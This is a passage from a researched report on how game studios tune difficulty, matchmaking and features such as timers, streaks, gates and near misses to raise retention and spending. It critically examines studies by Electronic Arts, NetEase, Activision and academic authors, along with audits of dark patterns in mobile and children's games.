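Aghdaie and colleagues describe more than the system Xue and colleagues tested. Their prediction can use a player's full history, including how much money she has spent, and a similar model can predict how much she will spend on items in the game. They justify longer play partly on the grounds that the longer someone plays a game, the more likely she is to enjoy it. That is often true when people choose how long to play a fixed game, but it is less reliable when software changes the game to prolong play, as the example of the last level shows.

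Players had suspected for years that Electronic Arts secretly adjusted matches in its football games, but a patent does not show that a company uses an invention. According to GamesRadar's *EA releases statement refuting claims of dynamic difficulty in FIFA 19*, a community manager said that FIFA did not use the technology and that the company had designed it to explore ways of helping players stuck in one part of a game.

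A class action then alleged that Electronic Arts adjusted difficulty in Ultimate Team, a mode of its sports games. The plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed the case on February 11, 2021, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA dropped*. In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, Electronic Arts says it had given the plaintiffs technical information and access to its engineers. The company also says that it has never used dynamic difficulty adjustment in FIFA, Madden or NHL and never will, and that it would not use it to give anyone an advantage or disadvantage in online multiplayer modes.

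Electronic Arts filed a continuation of the patent in October 2020, and suspicion returned when the patent office published it in 2021. GameSpot's *EA Patent On Adaptive Difficulty System Outlines Ways To Keep You Playing* notes that the continuation contained nothing new. The company said the uses described in its patents were "merely examples" and did not indicate its plans, according to theGeek's *Electronic Arts* (2021).

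Electronic Arts's denials don't contradict the published experiment, because they cover its sports games and online multiplayer modes, while Xue and colleagues tested a single-player match-three game. They also write that the company used the technique successfully in several games. GameSpot reports that none of the company's online games use the system, which is a broader claim than the company's own wording.

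### Choosing opponents by the risk of quitting

In a two-player game, much of the difficulty depends on the opponent. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill because designers assume that players want fair matches. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) question this assumption in *EOMM* (Engagement Optimized Matchmaking). Four of them also worked on the match-three system.

In a popular Electronic Arts game, the share of players who stopped playing for at least seven days varied with their recent results.

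| Last three results, most recent last | Share who stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win (also draw, loss, win; loss, draw, win; and three draws) | 2.6% to 2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss (also draw, loss, loss; and loss, draw, loss) | 4.6% to 4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

A player who wins after two losses is about half as likely to stop as one who loses a third time. The outcome of the round may not cause all of this difference, since a tired player, for example, may be more likely both to lose and to stop for the day.

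For every possible pair of waiting players, the software estimates the chance of each result from their skill ratings. It then predicts how likely each player is to quit after each result. If players A and B meet, their combined risk, leaving out draws, is:

P(A wins) × [A's risk after a win + B's risk after a loss] + P(B wins) × [A's risk after a loss + B's risk after a win]

The software pairs everyone so that the total of these figures is as low as possible. Mathematicians call this a minimum weight perfect matching, and computers can find one quickly even for large groups.

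This can favor uneven matches, as a small example shows (again our own calculation). Two strong players have each just lost twice, and two weaker players have each just won twice. A strong player beats a weaker one 80% of the time, and nobody draws. If the software pairs them by skill, the four risks add up to 16.35 percentage points. If it gives each strong player a weaker opponent, the total falls to 15.6 points. The strong players probably end their losing streaks, but the weaker ones win 20% of the time instead of 50%.

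If the weaker players are the ones who have lost twice, mismatches raise the total to 17.1 points, so the software pairs everyone by skill. It can't help the weaker players because there are no opponents they can beat.

### Evidence from simulation

Chen and colleagues tested EOMM only in a simulation. They used data on 36.9 million matches between 1.68 million people and counted players as retained if they played again within eight hours. With 500 people waiting, EOMM retained an average of 261.2 people after one round of matches, compared with 259.2 for skill-based matching. They reported an average advantage of about 0.7% across group sizes, although skill-based matching retained more people in the smallest group, which had 100.

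The simulated players quit with exactly the probabilities that EOMM used to pair them. The test therefore shows how well the method works if its predictions are right, but real players might behave differently.

The simulation also leaves out a possible benefit of fair matches. It predicts quitting from whether someone wins, loses or draws the coming match, so a close win counts the same as a one-sided win. It sets the chance of a draw at 20% for every pair of players, because draws in the data were almost unrelated to the difference in skill. If people enjoy close matches for their own sake, a system built this way will undervalue those matches.

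Chen and colleagues suggest that the small advantage would compound over 20 matches into 15% more retained players, but they did not simulate the same people over 20 matches. They also point out that a studio could use the same method for a goal other than retention, such as playing time or spending.

Electronic Arts patented related methods. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,327* describes a patent issued in 2019 for grouping players by analyzing a graph of connections between them. Its *U.S. Patent No. 10,610,786* describes another, issued in 2020, for choosing opponents using criteria that include predicted retention, skill, play style and waiting time.

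*EnMatch*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese game company NetEase, extends the approach to team games. They analyzed a game with three players on each side and found that the effect of losing depended on a player's role. After three losses in a row, 8.4% of players quit if they had played the main role each time, compared with 6.2% if they had played a supporting role. Teams that combined one high-ranked player with two low-ranked ones also chatted more and gave each other more upvotes than evenly ranked teams. NetEase deployed the resulting system in two games.

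### Planning matches over time

EOMM plans one round of matches at a time. In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (*Management Science*, 2026), Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei plan a long series of rounds, because each match changes which players are at risk of quitting in the next one. They define engagement as the number of active players added up over time, which is again a measure of the amount of play.

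The simplest version of the model has two skill levels. A strong player always beats a weak one, equally skilled players each win half the time, and players quit after two losses in a row. With skill-based matching, a player who has just won stays for five more periods on average, and one who has just lost stays for three.

Suppose a strong player has just lost and a weak one has just won. If the software keeps matching both by skill, they can expect a combined eight more periods of play. If it makes them play each other once, the strong player wins and is safe, while the weak player loses but does not yet quit. Both remain active for the next period and can then expect a combined eight more, for a total of ten, which is two more than if they were matched by skill throughout.

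In an earlier summary, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei reported that the best policy makes as many of these matches as possible. If there are too many weak players, it also pairs strong opponents with some weak players who are one loss from quitting. In the simple model, those weak players are certain to lose and leave.

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei used 5.4 million matches from Lichess, a free online chess site, to estimate the effect in a real game. They estimated how losing affects people's decisions to stop, then calculated how long people would have played with different opponents. The best policy would have increased engagement by 4% to 6% compared with skill-based matching. With other mixes of strong and weak players, the gain ranged from about 3% to 7%. Random matching reduced engagement in every case, by up to 8%. They did not change the pairings on Lichess, so these estimated gains, like those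 of EOMM, depend on a model of how people behave.

They also proved that the total benefit is finite, whereas the EOMM researchers had expected it to keep compounding. The gain can still be large in theory, up to 50% under certain conditions according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). In the same announcement, Lei says that well-designed policies can extend play "without sacrificing overall balance". But in the simple model, the extra play comes from matches whose result is certain in advance.

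The study also covers letting people pay for an advantage. This can increase total engagement when most players are weak, because it changes the mix of skill levels. The result gives little indication of whether players would consider the game fair.

*Behavioral Market Design for Online Gaming Platforms*, another study of online chess, found that some people are more likely to quit after a loss and others after a win. Matching players based on this difference could substantially change how long they play. To keep people who tend to quit after a win playing, a site would have to give them opponents who are likely to beat them, even if they would have been happy to win and stop.

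### A live test of looser skill matching

In early 2024, Activision relaxed the skill limits in matchmaking for half of its North American players in the shooting game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III and left them unchanged for the other half. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) reports the results after a month. With relaxed limits, the most skilled tenth of players were more likely to return within 14 days than similarly skilled players in the control group, but return rates fell significantly for the other 90%. Players in most skill groups were also more likely to leave during a match, and one-sided results became more common for everyone.

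Activision did not choose opponents to reduce the risk of quitting, so the test does not show that EOMM would fail. It suggests that mismatches can do harm that a model based only on wins and losses may not capture. Even perfectly fair matches produce some losing streaks. If every player has an even chance of winning each match, about 3% will lose their next five matches.

Activision acknowledges it has "no direct measure" of fun. It uses surveys as well as playing time, match results and the share of players who leave during a match. It has found that players who report less fun are more likely to leave early, which is some reason to treat leaving early as a sign of dissatisfaction.

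## What easier levels did to play and spending

A studio that sells boosters has a reason to make levels hard, and Ascarza and colleagues found that players of the match-three game they studied tended to spend more on hard levels. They measured a level's difficulty by the average number of attempts players needed to clear it. They counted only players who eventually reached level 100, because weaker players tend to quit early, which would make later levels look easier than they are. Across the first 100 levels, the correlation between difficulty and the chance that a player spent money in a given round was 0.553, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

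Difficulty had a correlation of 0.880 with the share of players who quit at a level. This is partly because people play more rounds on a hard level, which gives them more chances to quit. The correlation between difficulty and the chance of quitting in any single round was 0.394.

A correlation shows how regularly two things go together, but not how much money a hard level earns or what the players who quit would have spent later. To find that out, a studio has to change the difficulty for some players and track them over time.

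### A trial with 330,000 players

When the game's owner introduced software that made boards easier for players who seemed to be losing interest, it designed and ran an experiment that lasted about 50 days. Ascarza and colleagues analyzed the data. Players became eligible if they had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. About 330,000 people qualified, and they played 79 million rounds in total, including rounds from before the trial. The company randomly assigned about 42% of these players to the group with easier boards.

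Levels kept the same order and goals. The software changed only how often pieces of the same color appeared next to each other and how often players got "special chips" that clear several pieces at once. For someone just under the limit of 20 rounds in the past week, it raised the chance of adjacent matching pieces by 20% and the chance of special chips by 10%. For someone who had played five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100% and 45%. Every midnight, the software counted the past week's rounds and set the difficulty for the next 24 hours.

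The cleanest comparison uses each player's first day in the trial, before differences in how much the groups played could affect the difficulty they received.

| Result | Ordinary boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| New levels cleared per person | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Chance of starting another round within 10 minutes, with lives left | 81.8% | 83.9% |
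| Played the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played at least once in the next 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Played at least once in the next 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

The win rate rose by an average of 14.1 percentage points, ranging from 3 points with the mildest adjustment to 19 with the strongest. Players also cleared almost twice as many new levels. Some of the 1.25 extra rounds follow from winning more often, since five lives last about eight rounds at the lower win rate and ten at the higher one. But players who still had lives left also became more likely to keep playing.

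Over the next 30 days, people in the group with easier boards played on one more day than the others and played about ten more rounds. On average they reached level 44 instead of 42. Ascarza and colleagues put the overall increase in engagement at about 20%. Xue and colleagues' system had raised the number of rounds played by only 4% to 8%, but they tested it on players in general. This trial covered people who had slowed down and so had more room to play more.

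The monthly figures measure the effect of the rule as a whole, not the effect of a permanently easier game, because anyone who returned to playing 20 rounds a week also returned to ordinary boards.

### Fewer boosters, more payments at gates

The company had expected people to spend more when the game was harder, and within a single round this was partly right. Players on easier boards needed less help, so they used boosters and similar extras in 2.04% of rounds, compared with 2.29% in the other group. They also spent coins in slightly fewer rounds. Both groups spent real money in about 0.13% of rounds.

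Total spending still rose on the first day because people played more rounds. For every 10,000 players, someone spent real money in 57 rounds with ordinary boards and 69 with easier boards.

With easier levels, players were also more willing to pay once they reached a gate. In rounds they played while blocked by a gate, the chance of spending coins to open it rose from 0.55% to 0.63%, and the chance of spending real money rose from 0.105% to 0.124%. Ascarza and colleagues attribute this to progress, arguing that someone who has just cleared several levels wants to see the next one and will pay to avoid a five-day wait. In the game's ordinary data, too, players who paid at a gate had cleared more new levels that day than those who did not.

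The result for coins is strong, but players start with free coins, so spending them doesn't necessarily bring in money. The result for real money is weaker, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 40, and Ascarza and colleagues tested many outcomes. The easier boards also changed who reached a gate, so the two groups of people waiting there were no longer random samples. The pattern remained, though, when the researchers controlled for how much people had played before the trial.

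They estimate that the rule brought in about eight cents more per player over 30 days (seven elsewhere in the paper). The company did not share its advertising revenue, so they assumed that it earned $7 per thousand views and showed one advertisement every five rounds, which comes to 0.14 cents a round. The paper prints 1.40 cents, but only the lower figure fits the total. About 79% of the extra revenue came from purchases and 21% from advertising. At an average of $4.21 per purchase, the purchase share amounts to about one additional purchase for every 67 players.

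Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, misreports these shares in its summary of the research as a 21% rise in advertising revenue and a rise of up to 79% in purchase revenue. The actual percentage increase in revenue is unknown because the company disguised its sales figures.

The benefit to the company varied by type of player. People who had bought something before level 20 brought in more than twice the average extra revenue, although their playing time rose no more than other players'. Those who had already failed many times at their current level increased their play more than average, but they brought in the least extra revenue of any group the researchers examined. Players with more levels left before the next gate increased both their play and their spending by more than those closer to it.

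### Helping the people who play least

This company's rule made the game easier for people who were playing little, whatever their skill, whereas Hamlet and similar systems make a game easier for people who are doing badly. Ascarza and colleagues treat low play as a sign that enjoyment has declined, which is often reasonable. But the rule gave the strongest adjustment to someone who happily played five rounds every Sunday, and none to someone who lost 60 rounds in a week on one level.

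Korbut is concerned about this second kind of player. On a level where 80% of attempts fail, people need five attempts on average, but he writes that some will try 50 times and still not win. These players are too few to affect a studio's retention figures much, but he considers them among the most loyal and says designers should help them. He calls them unlucky, but most are probably weaker players for whom the level is much harder than the average suggests. If everyone had a 20% chance on each attempt, only about one player in 70,000 would lose 50 times in a row.

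The rule also stops making boards easier once a player becomes more active. A player who returns after a break wins about half her rounds, plays more, passes the limit of 20 and gets ordinary boards the next day. Ascarza and colleagues leave open how players behave when the old difficulty returns, and whether easy boards keep them from improving. Players who knew about the rule could take a week off before a hard level to make it easier, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone noticed it.

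The trial included only people who had slowed down, so it cannot show how easier boards would affect regular players. Ascarza and colleagues expect that people who like a challenge might react badly if the game became much too easy.

### Choosing the difficulty that earns the most

In *Personalized Content, Engagement, and Monetization in a Mobile Puzzle Game*, Helmers, Pape and colleagues (2025) studied a more ambitious adjustment, in which a studio uses what it knows about each player to choose the difficulty that would bring in the most revenue. Runge also worked on this study.

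The researchers had detailed records of play, and they built a structural model instead of running a trial of personalized difficulty. A structural model is a set of equations describing how people make decisions. Researchers fit it to past behavior, then use it to calculate what people would do under untried conditions.

According to the model, the developer had already set the average difficulty at the level that maximized revenue, but personalizing difficulty would raise revenue by a further 71%. Both can be true if players differ enough. For example, one player might spend the most when levels take three attempts and another when they take seven. Five attempts might be the best single setting, but both players would spend more if each had their own.

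This helps reconcile the study with the trial, in which easier boards brought in more money. In the trial, the company made the game easier only for people who had slowed down, which is a simple kind of personalization. The result does not imply that the studio would have earned more by making the game easier for all its players.

The 71% is much less certain than the trial's results because it depends on the model. As a rough comparison, the number of rounds with a real-money purchase rose by about a fifth on the first day of the trial.

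In the model, personalized difficulty increases engagement overall. The smallest spenders increase their spending by the largest percentage, but most of the additional money comes from the biggest spenders. Software with this goal would also make the game harder for any player who would then spend more, which the company's rule never did.

### Balancing levels for advertising and purchases

Studios that earn money from both ads and purchases have no simple rule for setting difficulty. Korbut reported in 2026 that levels that seem too easy sometimes bring in excellent revenue, and levels that seem too hard sometimes have the best retention. A designer would expect the opposite if difficulty simply sold boosters and drove players away.

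SayGames gives each new set of levels to a small group of players first. It tracks how often they fail, how many attempts they make, how long a level takes and how many ads they choose to watch for a reward. In one game, the studio made parts of the difficulty curve slightly easier without redesigning any levels, and Korbut writes that the game felt less frustrating. SayGames's monthly revenue from purchases grew from $3.53 million in May 2024 to $8.49 million in May 2026. Korbut gives part of the credit to better control of difficulty, but the company was also expanding into puzzle games that combine ads with purchases, so the growth doesn't show how much that control contributed.

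He also recommends designing for a "close win", in which a player seems about to lose and then recovers. Players who have experienced this are less likely to give up on a level that is going badly. Korbut says they are also more willing to pay or watch an advertisement, because a booster now gives them a chance to recover. Players could therefore buy quite different numbers of boosters on two levels with the same win rate, and a studio that monitored only the win rate would not know why.

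### Testing levels on simulated players

A studio can measure how hard a level is once people have played it, but by then a bad level may have driven some of them away. Designers can test new levels themselves, but this is slow and the results depend on their own skill. Studios can also use software that plays the game.

In *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games*, Kristensen and Burelli (2024) tested this on the first 500 levels of Lily's Garden, a Tactile Games title in which players tap groups of matching pieces to remove them. They trained a separate program, or agent, for each level. Each agent receives the board as a grid of numbers and chooses where to tap. It improves through reinforcement learning, trying many actions and learning to repeat those that earn points. It earns points for collecting the pieces the level requires, finishing the level and using powerful combinations.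 It also gets a bonus for finishing with moves to spare and a penalty for needing more moves than a real player would have.

Such agents usually play worse than people, so a studio can't treat their results as a forecast. But levels that are hard for an agent also tend to be hard for people. Kristensen and Burelli therefore fed the agents' results into a second model that predicts how many attempts real players will need. The predictions were most accurate when they combined the agents' results with statistics about groups of real players.

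Most of the levels studied took about 3.2 attempts on average, which means a pass rate of roughly 31%. Since quitting rises with the number of attempts, a studio can use its records from older levels to estimate how many players will quit at a new one.

The same approach can produce forecasts for individual players. *Personalized Game Difficulty Prediction* (2022) used a technique from film and product recommendation systems to predict how many attempts a player will need on a later level, based on her results so far and other people's results on that level. On its own, the technique fails for a new level because nobody has played it yet. Simulated players can supply the missing data, so a studio could in principle choose a suitable difficulty for each person before releasing the level.

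These forecasts cover difficulty but not enjoyment. They also show that finishing a game without paying can be hard even when it is possible. Tactile Games designs every level in Lily's Garden so that players can clear it without boosters, but the harder ones take about seven attempts on average, and some people need 30 or more.

### A better game or a better moment to charge

On a favorable reading of the trial, retention tuning corrected a short-sighted revenue target. The company believed that hard boards made money, and a manager who looked only at booster use per round would have kept them. But the easier boards did better when play and spending were measured over a whole month, and players on them won more often and had less reason to buy boosters. Netzer calls the result a "win-win strategy".

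A less favorable reading is that the company found a better moment to charge. It removed some of the difficulty but kept the gates, and players became more willing to pay at them. Lifting the five-day wait costs the company nothing. Players who paid to avoid it were paying to get past an obstacle the studio had created, as they were when they bought boosters for a hard level.

Pape, Helmers and colleagues had looked at gates in an earlier paper, *Price Discrimination and Big Data* (2021), which analyzed 292,179 people who installed a match-three game in 2013. Its rules were much like those of the game in the trial. Each player started with 70 coins and a gate cost 70, so players who saved their coins could open one gate for free. Players could also open a gate with stars, which they earned by playing levels well.

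The developer randomly gave some players an additional gate at level 20. Those who had enough stars to pass it went on to play an average of 123 rounds before stopping, compared with 121 for similar players who had no gate there, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Pape and colleagues conclude that people do not plan ahead for later gates. If so, players decide whether to spend time on a game without considering what they will need to continue. But these players had just passed a gate with stars they already had, and may have thought that gates were easy to get through.

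In another version, the developer no longer let players use stars to open gates. Among players who reached the gate at level 40, the share who paid real money to open it rose from 7.7% to 10.6%. A studio can evidently earn more from a gate by removing free ways to open it, without improving the levels beyond it.

Easier boards increased both play and total spending among people who had slowed down, which supports the company's original belief. The rule was also fairly benign, since players got help whether or not they had ever paid. The evidence that players benefited is weaker. Columbia Business School says that easier levels increase enjoyment, but the trial did not measure enjoyment. A studio that aimed the same help at whoever would bring in the most revenue would favor previous spenders over people who had been stuck on a level for days.

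The company could have measured enjoyment by asking people in both groups how much they liked the game, soon after playing and again a month later. The survey would have had to include people who had quit. Higher ratings among people with easier boards would suggest that they played more because the game was better. If the ratings were equal, they might have played more because they wanted to reach the next level than because they enjoyed the game more.

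A studio could test the payments better by asking buyers a week later whether they were glad they had paid or wished they had waited. About 4% of players in the data bought something, or roughly 13,000 people, so even if only one in 20 replied, the studio would have about 650 answers. These would also help to show whether the gate was a dark pattern, a design that benefits the designer by leading users to act against their own interests. The studio could also give some players easier boards with no gates, which would show how much of the extra play people wanted for its own sake.

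Runge said on Game Economist Cast's *Should Match-3 Players Choose Their Difficulty?* (2023) that good field experiments are very hard to run without close ties to a company. He built the analytics team at a games company in Berlin before he became an academic.

Average spending also doesn't show who paid. Among 1,000 players, the extra purchases in the trial came to about $63 in a month. Fifteen people might each have made one purchase they could easily afford, or one person might have made all 15. To distinguish these cases, the company would have to publish how spending was distributed in each group. It would also need to know how much of the increase came from children, people with little money and people who have trouble controlling their spending.

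## Timers, streaks and near misses

Players of the match-three game in the trial paid to get past gates, although gates don't improve the levels. Free-to-play games have many features like this. Waiting times, daily rewards and requests from friends affect when people come back, and can raise retention without changing the puzzles.

### Dark patterns in games

Much of the vocabulary for criticizing such features dates from *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013), which describes seven dark patterns and sorts them by what the player loses.

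| What the player loses | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Grinding | Repeating dull tasks to gain levels in World of Warcraft |
| Time | Playing by appointment | FarmVille crops that wither if the player doesn't harvest them in time |
| Money | Pay to skip | An item in Angry Birds that clears a level the player is stuck on |
| Money | Pre-delivered content | A $20 charge to unlock 12 characters already on the disc of Street Fighter X Tekken |
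| Money | Monetized rivalries | Paid power-ups that players need for a high place on a shared score list |
| Social standing | Social pyramid schemes | FarmVille farms that hardly grow unless the player recruits friends |
| Social standing | Impersonation | A message in SimCity Social about a gift that the friend never sent |

Candy Crush Saga appears under two of these headings. It compared players' scores with those of their Facebook friends, who might have bought boosters. It could also post about players' progress without their knowledge, as if they had written the posts themselves.

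Zagal and colleagues started with a simple definition, which covered any design that a game's creator intentionally uses to give players a negative experience. This would include PainStation, which gives electric shocks to people who have chosen to play it, so they added that players must not have consented. That still included Eternal Darkness, a horror game that unsettles players with fake messages about crashes and deleted files. They therefore added that the experience must be against players' best interests. The final version loosens the consent condition, requiring only that players are unlikely to have consented.

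The condition about intent separates dark patterns from ordinary bad design, such as fights so easy that they waste the player's time, but it fits poorly with how many studios work. A studio that runs hundreds of A/B tests may keep a countdown because retention rose, without anyone wanting players to have a worse time. Byers et al. (2026), drawing on practitioners, describe developers' metrics as both a design resource and a target. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of intent by covering practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect" (quoted in Chen, Wang and Xiao, 2026, *The Prevalence and Co-occurrences of Dark Patterns*).

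Deciding what is in a player's interest is harder, because someone can enjoy an evening of play and regret it the next morning. Zagal and colleagues suggest considering how likely players are to feel they wasted their time or to regret spending money, which researchers can find out by asking them. They also accept some deception for the player's benefit, such as racing games that secretly speed up rivals to keep a race close. By that standard, secretly giving a frustrated player an easier board is acceptable, but giving her a hard one because she will probably tolerate another loss is more difficult to justify.

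According to Zagal and colleagues, a pattern is no longer dark once players understand its effects well enough to agree to it, and they want players to develop "manipulation literacy". On this view, the same timer can be dark for a newcomer and harmless for a veteran. But understanding may not be enough, since Zagal and colleagues also note that people find it hard to act against their biases even when they are aware of them.

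Players may also end up with a different game from the one they agreed to play. In SimCity Social, each action uses energy, and the player's city grows faster than her energy supply. Eventually she has to pay, or wait longer and longer, to play as she did at the beginning. She probably didn't consent to that when she installed the game.

### Four ways to bring a player back

An energy timer starts when a player runs out of lives or energy, often in the middle of a level she wants to finish. She sees a countdown and an offer to end the wait. The lives and gates in the game that Ascarza and colleagues studied work this way. The usual explanation is that an interrupted player stays curious about the level and grows impatient. A timer shortens each session but spreads play over more sessions and more days, which can raise retention. It also earns money from players who pay to skip the wait.

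Daily rewards work on people who had no particular wish to play. According to Pixel Poppers' *How Engagement Rewards Backfire* (2018), a player opens the game in a spare moment to collect the reward, then decides she may as well play for a while since it is already running. A streak, or count of consecutive days played, adds something to lose. Skipping a day can wipe out months of effort rather than just one reward, so the pressure to play grows with the count.

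Daily active users and day-N retention rise the most. Suppose a woman plays for 20 minutes on ten days a month, and a daily reward brings her back for one minute on the other 20 days. Her days of play triple, but her total playing time rises only from 200 to 220 minutes. A studio that tracked only daily users would see a great success. If it also tracked minutes per day of play, it would see them fall from 20 to about seven, and might suspect that she was only collecting the reward.

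Frommel and Mandryk (2022), in *Daily Quests or Daily Pests?*, found that some players experienced such rewards as beneficial, while others experienced them as negative or as an obligation or chore.

An appointment sets a deadline as well as a waiting time. In FarmVille, a player planted a crop, waited a fixed number of hours in real time and came back to harvest it for points and supplies. If she came back too late, the crop had withered and lost its value. Most crops lasted no more than about 24 hours, so players had to fit their days around the farm. Players probably return because they are reluctant to lose something they have already paid for or worked for. The deadline therefore increases the number of visits and lets the studio choose their timing. Zagal and colleagues object to the withering, but not to waiting for a harvest. They also consider appointments harmless if players can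 ignore them and still progress. Some Pokémon appear only at night, for example, but a player can finish the game without catching them.

Players can feel obliged to friends to keep playing after they lose interest in the game. FarmVille players needed "neighbors", who sent gifts and helped to tend the farm. One player quoted by Zagal and colleagues wrote that it was almost impossible to advance with fewer than eight neighbors unless you paid. His mother joined because a friend asked her to, then persuaded her husband, two sisters, her son and his fiancée to join. That one request brought in six players without the studio having to advertise to them. It also helped to retain them, since anyone who quit would be letting down a relative.

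### Almost winning in Candy Crush

A near miss is a loss that comes close to a win, such as two matching symbols on a slot machine that pays out for three. Candy Crush Saga draws attention to near misses. When a player runs out of moves, the game shows that she is out of moves, and if she came close to the goal, it also shows how close, for example that she needed just two more jellies.

In *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*, Larche, Musielak and Dixon (2016) tested how players respond to wins, clear losses and near misses. They recruited 60 students who had reached at least level 70 and analysed results from 57, of whom 48 were women. Each student played eight rounds of the real game, or nine if the first eight had not included all three outcomes. To make all three likely, the researchers chose levels 15 below the student's personal best. They counted a loss as a near miss if the game's message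 showed that the player was within three moves of winning.

Sensors on the students' fingers recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. After every round, the students rated how aroused and frustrated they felt and how strongly they wanted to continue.

| Measure | Near miss compared with a clear loss | Near miss compared with a win |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate in the last 30 seconds | Higher | No significant difference |
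| Change in skin conductance over the last 30 seconds | No significant difference | Smaller rise |
| Self-rated arousal | Higher | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Higher | Higher |
| Urge to continue | Higher, but borderline | No significant difference |
| Pause before moving on | 1.9 seconds after both | 1.9 seconds, against 12 after a win |

The pause after a win is long partly because some players watched the game's animations to the end. Larche and colleagues interpret a short pause combined with high arousal as a sign of frustration, but players paused just as briefly after clear losses.

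The finding about the urge to continue matters most for retention, and it is weak. Larche and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05, but their test statistic gives about 0.056, just above the usual limit for significance. The comparison was also one of nine they made among the ratings. The difference between near misses and wins could easily be due to chance, yet they write in their summary that near misses produced the strongest urge of any outcome.

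Because the students played the real game, the researchers could not assign near misses at random. A near miss often follows good play, which may itself make people want to continue. They also did not test whether people acted on the urge to continue, since everyone went on to the next round regardless.

Near misses would be a clear example of wanting without liking if they increased the urge to play while reducing pleasure. Larche and colleagues measured frustration, not pleasure, and more frustration doesn't necessarily mean less pleasure, since people who enjoy puzzles often enjoy frustrating ones.

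### Later tests of the near-miss effect

In *Near Miss in a Video Game* (2019), Finserås, Krossbakken and colleagues made random assignment possible by having the developers of a cycling game fix the result of each race in advance, whatever the player did. Forty students each raced four times, in varying order: a loss by about ten seconds, a loss by half a second, a win by half a second and a win by ten seconds.

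The near miss had no detectable effect on the urge to continue, which averaged 3.9 out of 10 after a narrow loss and 4.2 after a heavy one. Ratings of the game, including enjoyment, were also statistically indistinguishable after the two kinds of loss, though people rated the game higher when they won. The study was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one. Finserås and colleagues suggest that a near miss may matter more to people who have invested time in a game, as Larche's experienced players had.

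Neither video-game study settles the matter, and the larger body of gambling research is divided. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) reports a series of replications with online samples. Near misses made people more motivated to continue, sped up their play and led them to bet more on the next spin. People also rated near misses as more positive than other losses, the opposite of what the original study had found, so in these experiments the urge to play and the pleasantness of the outcome rose together.

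People who want to continue do not always do so. In *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, Stange and Dixon (2020) gave students two scratch cards each. Everyone won $5 on the first card. The second was a near miss for half of them and an ordinary loss for the rest, and they could then spend their winnings on another card. The near miss increased the urge to gamble, but 16% of those who had one bought another card, compared with 21% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and with 137 people in the analysis, a near miss could still increase the share who buy a card by up to about eight percentage points.

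*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* reports experiments in which near misses did not make people play longer, in line with several less-cited studies. It does not rule out an effect on other choices, such as how much someone bets, which would be consistent with Palmer's results.

Near misses therefore probably increase the urge to gamble, but the evidence that they keep people playing is poor, and in video games even the effect on the urge is doubtful. Candy Crush's owner could easily test this by showing half its players the message about how close they came, telling the other half only that they had run out of moves, and comparing how many in each group start another round or buy extra moves. This would separate the effect of the message from the effect of having played well.

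### How common these designs are

Researchers have audited mobile games by playing them and by collecting players' reports. Chen, Wang and Xiao studied the 50 highest-earning free-to-play games on Google Play in the United States as of June 16, 2025. One researcher recorded about an hour of play in each game, and another coded the recordings against a list of dark patterns. In preliminary results, more than 80% of the games combined playing by appointment with psychological manipulation, in-game currencies and purchases of items that players use up. An hour of play would miss any pressure that begins later, but the list is broad enough to count every game that sells boosters or a subscription, which many players would not consider manipulative.

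*Level Up or Game Over* (Niknejad, Mildner and colleagues, 2024) used a website where players report dark patterns in games. The site listed 52,111 games, but only 1,496 had any ratings, and 161 of those had no reported dark patterns. Of the 843 games the site classed as "dark", 97% were free to download, compared with 53% of those it classed as "healthy".

The people who use such a site are looking for dark patterns and may choose to rate games that annoyed them. Its totals also reflect popularity more than they seem to. The "dark" games averaged 31 reports of monetary patterns each, but the site lists at most 12 patterns in any category, so many of these must come from different people reporting the same pattern. Niknejad and colleagues could not check who submitted the ratings or whether anyone did so repeatedly.

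Children's apps use many of the same methods. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022) examined the apps that 160 children aged three to five used and found that only 20% of the apps had no manipulative features. Children from poorer families used apps with more of these features.

Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues (2025), in *Playful but Persuasive*, examined 20 free apps for children aged four and over, each with at least 50 million downloads and a "Teacher Approved" badge from Google. Two researchers spent an hour on each app, imitating a four-year-old by tapping whatever stood out and accepting every offer. They found dark patterns in all 20, with a median of 5.5 different kinds per app. In 13 apps, the patterns targeted children's emotions or senses. One game about a pet cat used sad animations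 and emotional notifications to bring children back. The pressure usually built gradually after a pleasant start, so a parent who tried an app for ten minutes could easily miss it.

Smaller or less formal checks support the same conclusion. *Designing for monetization* (Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez-García and Bonales-Daimiel, 2026) applied the categories of time, money and social pressure to nine of the highest-earning games of 2024. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2025) found unfair practices in the online games it tested and sent legal warnings to the companies responsible.

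These figures aren't comparable, because each audit used its own list of patterns and its own way of choosing games. They show that such designs are normal in popular free games, but they can't show how much the designs change what players do, because an auditor records whether a game has a countdown, not whether the countdown makes anyone play longer.

To measure how a feature affects retention, researchers need to add or remove it at random, and few have published such tests. The experiment that Pape and colleagues analyzed suggests that one gate does little harm to retention if players can open it for free, but it doesn't show what would happen if a studio removed all its timers and gates.

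### When a wait or a streak helps the player

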